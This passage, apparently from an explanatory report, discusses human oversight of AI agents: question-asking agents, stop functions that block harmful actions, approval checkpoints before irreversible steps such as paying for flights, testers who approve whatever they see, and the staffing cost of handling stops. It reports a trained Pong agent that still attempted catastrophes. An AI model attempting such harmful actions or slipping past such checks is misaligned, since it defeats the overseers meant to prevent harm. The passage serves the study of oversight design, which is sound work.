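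Plaut and colleagues expect a combination to also help with the slow decline in questions. Their agent starts with no knowledge, so it has to ask about every kind of situation. They suggest that an initial set of recorded data would remove this need and could greatly reduce the number of questions, but they leave this for future work.

A stop function is worth keeping even after training has made harmful actions rare, because the agent may still attempt them occasionally, as the trained Pong agent did. When Saunders and colleagues turned off only the randomness in that agent's choices, which looks like a precaution, its attempted catastrophes rose from about one per 100 episodes to about eight.

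The stop function takes little human time only if something other than a watching person triggers it. Saunders and colleagues used a trained program for this. Shi and DiFranzo suggest concentrating human attention just before consequential actions that are hard to reverse. An agent that books flights could search and compare freely, then show its user the exact itinerary, price and restrictions before it pays. The user would make one decision per booking, while they can still prevent a mistake.

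A human check adds little if people approve whatever they are shown, as most of Anthropic's testers did. Asking for fewer, better-timed decisions might help, but none of these experiments measured both the hours people spend and the harm they miss when they answer questions first and then handle only rare stops.

Someone also has to be there to handle those stops. If the ten robots run at the same time, keeping one person on duty throughout takes 1,000 human hours, which cancels the saving from the set-up unless that person can do other work. If the same person covers 200 robots, the ten robots' share is 50 hours. A small operator may therefore be better off letting its robots stop and wait until morning.
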